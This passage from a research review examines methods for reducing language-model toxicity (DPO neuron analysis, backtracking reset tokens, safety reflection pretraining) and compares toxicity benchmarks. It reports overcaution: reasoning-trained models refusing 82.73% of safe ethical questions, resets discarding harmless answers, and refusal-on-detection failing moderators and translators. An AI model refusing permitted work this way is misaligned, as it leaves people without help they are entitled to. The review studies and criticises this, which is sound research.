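The account of the toxic neurons was incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each untreated model to their post-DPO activations and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. The toxicity scores come from Detoxify, again on the challenging prompts. The paper reports log perplexity on Wikipedia text, which the table converts to perplexity.

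| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Perplexity before and after DPO | Share of DPO's effect from the toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545, 0.210 | 21.8, 23.3 | 24% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488, 0.245 | 100, 172 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507, 0.191 | 5.8, 7.5 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496, 0.241 | 7.0, 14.7 | 3.1% |

DPO reduced toxicity by about half or more in every model, but the toxic neurons accounted for at most a quarter of the reduction. The rest came from small shifts in almost all the other neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of the neurons pushed the text less towards toxicity and the others pushed it more, so the improvement is the difference between two large, opposing effects. Some of the helpful neurons promote language that is the opposite of toxic, and DPO makes them more active. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of all the helpful neurons into the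 untreated models, they reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma, and more than all of it in GPT-2 and Mistral.

Both studies found that the parameters hardly change. Their findings differ on whether a developer could find a small group of neurons responsible for toxicity and switch them off, which looks unlikely in the larger models. The converted perplexities also rose more than Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text more than doubled, although the overlap between its continuations and the real articles barely changed.

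In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of training on preferences, including DPO, on three families of open models and found that they changed the models' representations in distinct ways. The study covers preferences in general, so it doesn't show which method bypasses toxicity most reliably.

Researchers have also tried to remove a model's ability to produce toxic text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model until a second network can no longer tell toxic from non-toxic tokens by the model's internal representations. In GPT-2 small, the best version lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.512 to 0.191, with almost no change in perplexity (28.0 to 28.2). But if erasure works as intended, it could make a model worse at recognising abuse, the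 same objection researchers raise to filtering.

### Discarding a bad beginning

Preference training mainly teaches a model to avoid a bad answer from the first word. If the model starts one anyway, that beginning becomes part of the context and makes the rest of the answer likely to be bad too. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to start again when this happens. The model can produce a special reset token at any point, and the program then shows the user only the text after it.

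The training has two stages. In the first, the model reads a prompt and the beginning of an unsafe answer, and learns to produce the reset token followed by a safe answer. It isn't trained to predict the unsafe beginning, because that would make that beginning more likely. The classifier Llama Guard 2 checks randomly chosen beginnings until it finds one that is already unsafe, so that the model doesn't learn to reset before the answer becomes unsafe.

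In the second stage, DPO teaches the model when to reset. In one set of training pairs, an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer is preferred over the complete unsafe answer. In another, a safe answer is preferred over one that starts safely, resets and turns unsafe. This stage is necessary because after the first stage alone, Llama 3 8B used the reset token in only 0.2% of its answers to the test prompts, compared with 49.9% after both.

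The test consisted of 1,033 prompts, mostly harmful requests. The researchers started from base models and trained comparison models on the same data without resets. Only about a tenth of that data concerned safety.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers, most likely tokens only | Unsafe answers, random sampling | General helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, no resets | 10.8% | 25.2% | 5.20 |
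| Gemma 2 2B, resets | 6.1% | 7.6% | 4.96 |
| Llama 3 8B, no resets | 5.2% | 14.4% | 6.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, resets | 1.5% | 2.8% | 7.12 |

Resets helped most with random sampling, where an unlucky early token can start an unsafe answer. A single answer from a model with resets was also safer than the better of two answers from a model without them. Llama Guard 2 both selected training examples and scored the answers, so part of the gain could come from the model learning Llama Guard 2's errors.

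The unsafe beginning stays in the model's context during the rewrite, yet the new answers were almost always safe. A model that has learned what should follow unsafe text evidently doesn't have to continue it with more unsafe text. However, the test measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic continuations. A reset also deletes only the model's own words, so an insult in the user's message remains in the context.

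The Llama model reset in half of its answers, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers only about one time in 20. Many resets must have discarded a harmless beginning, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word of the final answer, and the system produced 12% less usable text per second. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's logit removed most of the delay and lost output with little loss of safety, while subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

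Starting over is wasteful when a long, useful answer contains one insult. A later method, BSAFE, lets the model go back only as far as the last acceptable passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a version in which the model states the type of violation and then how many tokens to delete. The paper also reports that BSAFE's training data made answers worse. On ordinary user requests, another model preferred a standard assistant's answers to those of the assistant trained on BSAFE's data in 71.8% of cases.

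### Judging each passage during pretraining

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) moves this kind of self-checking into pretraining. It argues that even perfectly clean data can teach unsafe behaviour. In its artificial medical world, a model learns which drugs cause which effects, including harmful ones, and can then work backwards from a harmful effect to a drug. The same argument applies to insults, which consist of ordinary words. Removing all text about harmful effects from the medical data stopped the model from working backwards in this way, but lowered its accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

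Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, leaves the documents as they are and adds judgements to them:

1. A program splits each document into passages of whole sentences, up to about 100 words long.
2. A small classifier with 0.6 billion parameters judges each passage.
3. The program inserts the verdict after the passage. An unsafe verdict includes the type of harm and a marker that tells the model to stop.

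The model learns to predict the verdicts along with the text, so it regularly practises judging what it has just read. During post-training, the program adds a verdict on the user's prompt and on each part of the answer. The trained model produces these verdicts itself as it writes. Each verdict follows the passage it judges and needs only ordinary generation, unlike the tags in *Safety Pretraining*, which could appear before the passage they described and needed a special way of generating text.

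The main model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The comparison model received verdicts only during post-training. The main model recognised 91.22% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.35% for the other model, but a smaller share of its warnings were correct (94.89%, compared with 97.75%). The method also did better at 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters, but models with verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size. Larger models might therefore need verdicts in only part of their pretraining.

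All the 1.7-billion-parameter models compared, including one without verdicts, refused nearly every direct harmful request, so the advantage appeared only in harder tests. It also depended on the model still producing verdicts after later training. When the model was trained on harmless mathematics problems, it still gave almost no unsafe answers if the developer took two precautions. These were mixing in about 30 reminder examples and beginning each answer with the marker that opens a verdict, which the model then continued itself. Without these precautions, it answered 20.75% of harmful requests.

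Li, Tang and colleagues did not report how often the model continued a toxic prompt with toxic text. A model that gives a verdict and then stops could avoid producing a run of insults, but it would not help someone who wants to know what an abusive message means.

### Assistants on toxic prompts in 2024

In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain and colleagues ran 62 older base and post-trained models on a sample of 5,000 prompts per language and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. The average score was 0.281 for base models and clearly lower for post-trained ones. Llama 2 13B Chat was the least toxic at 0.078, and the base model Pythia 6.9B was the most toxic at 0.328.

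Models trained on preferences were only slightly less toxic than models trained only to follow instructions. Using DPO or any of three other preference methods made almost no difference when the training data were the same, which suggests the examples matter more than the algorithm.

Jain and colleagues also measured how closely the toxicity of continuations tracked the toxicity of their prompts. The correlation was 0.65 for base models and 0.49 for preference-trained ones. Among highly toxic prompts alone, it fell to 0.16 for the preference-trained models. They take this as a sign of better protection, but it's weaker evidence than it looks, because a correlation usually shrinks when all the prompts have similar scores. Even a model that produced equally hostile text after every highly toxic prompt would have a correlation of zero.

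Post-training protected users less well in some languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, had an average toxicity of 0.197 in the languages with the most available text and 0.216 in those with the least. The multilingual models were least toxic in Russian and Dutch and most toxic in Hindi and Czech. Perspective's errors differ between languages, so a small gap between two languages may come from the classifier.

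These figures are for models without the filters a commercial service might add, and the prompts were excerpts from web pages. Multilingual models produced less toxic output when they answered a sample of real user messages, so the benchmark probably overstates how much toxicity most users see.

### Why there is no current ranking

More recent tests show that post-training still leaves substantial toxicity. In Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu's study, instruction-trained models were less toxic than the base models that almost always produced toxic text after toxic prompts. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four small assistants from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on prompts from ToxiGen, the collection of statements about demographic groups. Between 33.7% and 39.5% of their responses were toxic.

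Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest share in that test, 39.5%. Ko and colleagues had measured a toxicity probability of 0.892 for the same model on the challenging prompts, which corresponds to about 8.5% of single continuations if every prompt carries the same risk. The 39.5% figure is more than four times the 8.5% estimate because the prompts and measures differ, and neither is the model's general rate.

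Later training can also undo some of the improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compares ordinary assistants with versions further trained to reason step by step. Some versions learned by imitating written-out reasoning, and others through reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning. The table gives the expected toxicity of their final answers to 1,200 toxic prompts, on a scale up to 100.

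| Model | Neutral instruction | Instruction to avoid toxic content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistants | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| After reinforcement learning for reasoning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| After imitating written-out reasoning | 41.9 | 40.9 |

The instruction to avoid toxic content had almost no effect on the models trained to imitate reasoning. The extra training was meant to improve skills such as mathematics, and the rise in toxicity was unintended. If preference training works through many tiny shifts, later training could easily disturb them, but the study didn't test this by examining the models' neurons. The figures are averages over different sets of models, so they are better evidence that toxicity rises than of which training method raises it most.

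A developer can repeat safety training after teaching a model to reason, so these results from open models don't show how commercial assistants behave. According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, the developers' own technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cover safety and bias but not toxicity.

A safety score is a poor substitute for a toxicity score. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between Perspective's scores and those of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, but the scores differed systematically. Perspective was better at detecting open insults and hate speech, and Llama Guard was better at detecting harm in polite language. There seem to be no directly comparable public figures on how the leading assistants of 2025 and 2026 respond to the same toxic prompts, so the published evidence doesn't show which of them handles such prompts best.

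### The cost of needless refusals

A low toxicity score wouldn't settle the question, because a model that refuses every request would also get one. Nor does refusing more often necessarily make a model less toxic. On short ethical questions that a model could safely answer, the ordinary assistants refused 0.52% of the time. The versions that had imitated reasoning refused 82.73% of the time, yet they were the most toxic in the table above.

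The models' accuracy on these questions fell from 59.14% to 25.72%. The 25.72% can't be the share of all questions answered correctly if the models answered only 17.27% of them. Some replies counted as refusals may have contained a verdict, or the accuracy calculation may have excluded refusals. The rise in refusals is so large that it probably doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

Even an accurate detector causes many needless refusals if harmful requests are rare. If half of the responses in Li, Tang and colleagues' test were unsafe, their figures imply that the model with verdicts in pretraining wrongly flagged about 4.9% of safe responses, compared with 1.8% for the model with verdicts only in post-training. The first model misses fewer unsafe responses, but if only one response in 100 is unsafe in actual use, it raises about five false alarms for every unsafe response it catches,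 compared with about two for the second model.

### Moderators, translators and mediators

Moderators, translators and mediators often submit abusive text and need a response to the original wording, so they would presumably be wrongly refused far more often than the average user. An assistant that refuses whenever it detects abuse in the prompt will fail them however accurate its detector is, because the right response depends on what the user wants done with the text, which the detector doesn't assess.

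A refusal has one advantage over silently cleaning a toxic message, because the user knows the task wasn't done. A tenant who asks for a translation of a landlord's threat can then look for one elsewhere. But the tenant still has no translation, and a moderator with a long queue may have to read every message without help.

Preference training could teach the distinction directly. In one pair, the preferred answer would translate a slur accurately and the rejected one would refuse. In another, the user would ask the assistant to join in the abuse, and the preferred answer would decline. If both pairs contained the same insult, the model would have to learn from the request rather than the offensive word. None of the experiments above tested this. The backtracking models rarely reset on ordinary requests, but a moderator's request looks much more like the harmful prompts on which they reset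 half the time.

The usual toxicity measures can't test it either, since they penalise a correct translation of abuse and reward a refusal. A suitable test would give an assistant the same abusive message with different instructions, such as to translate it, judge it, summarise the complaint in it, or reply to it. Human raters could then count separately how often the assistant added abuse of its own, lost part of the meaning, or refused.
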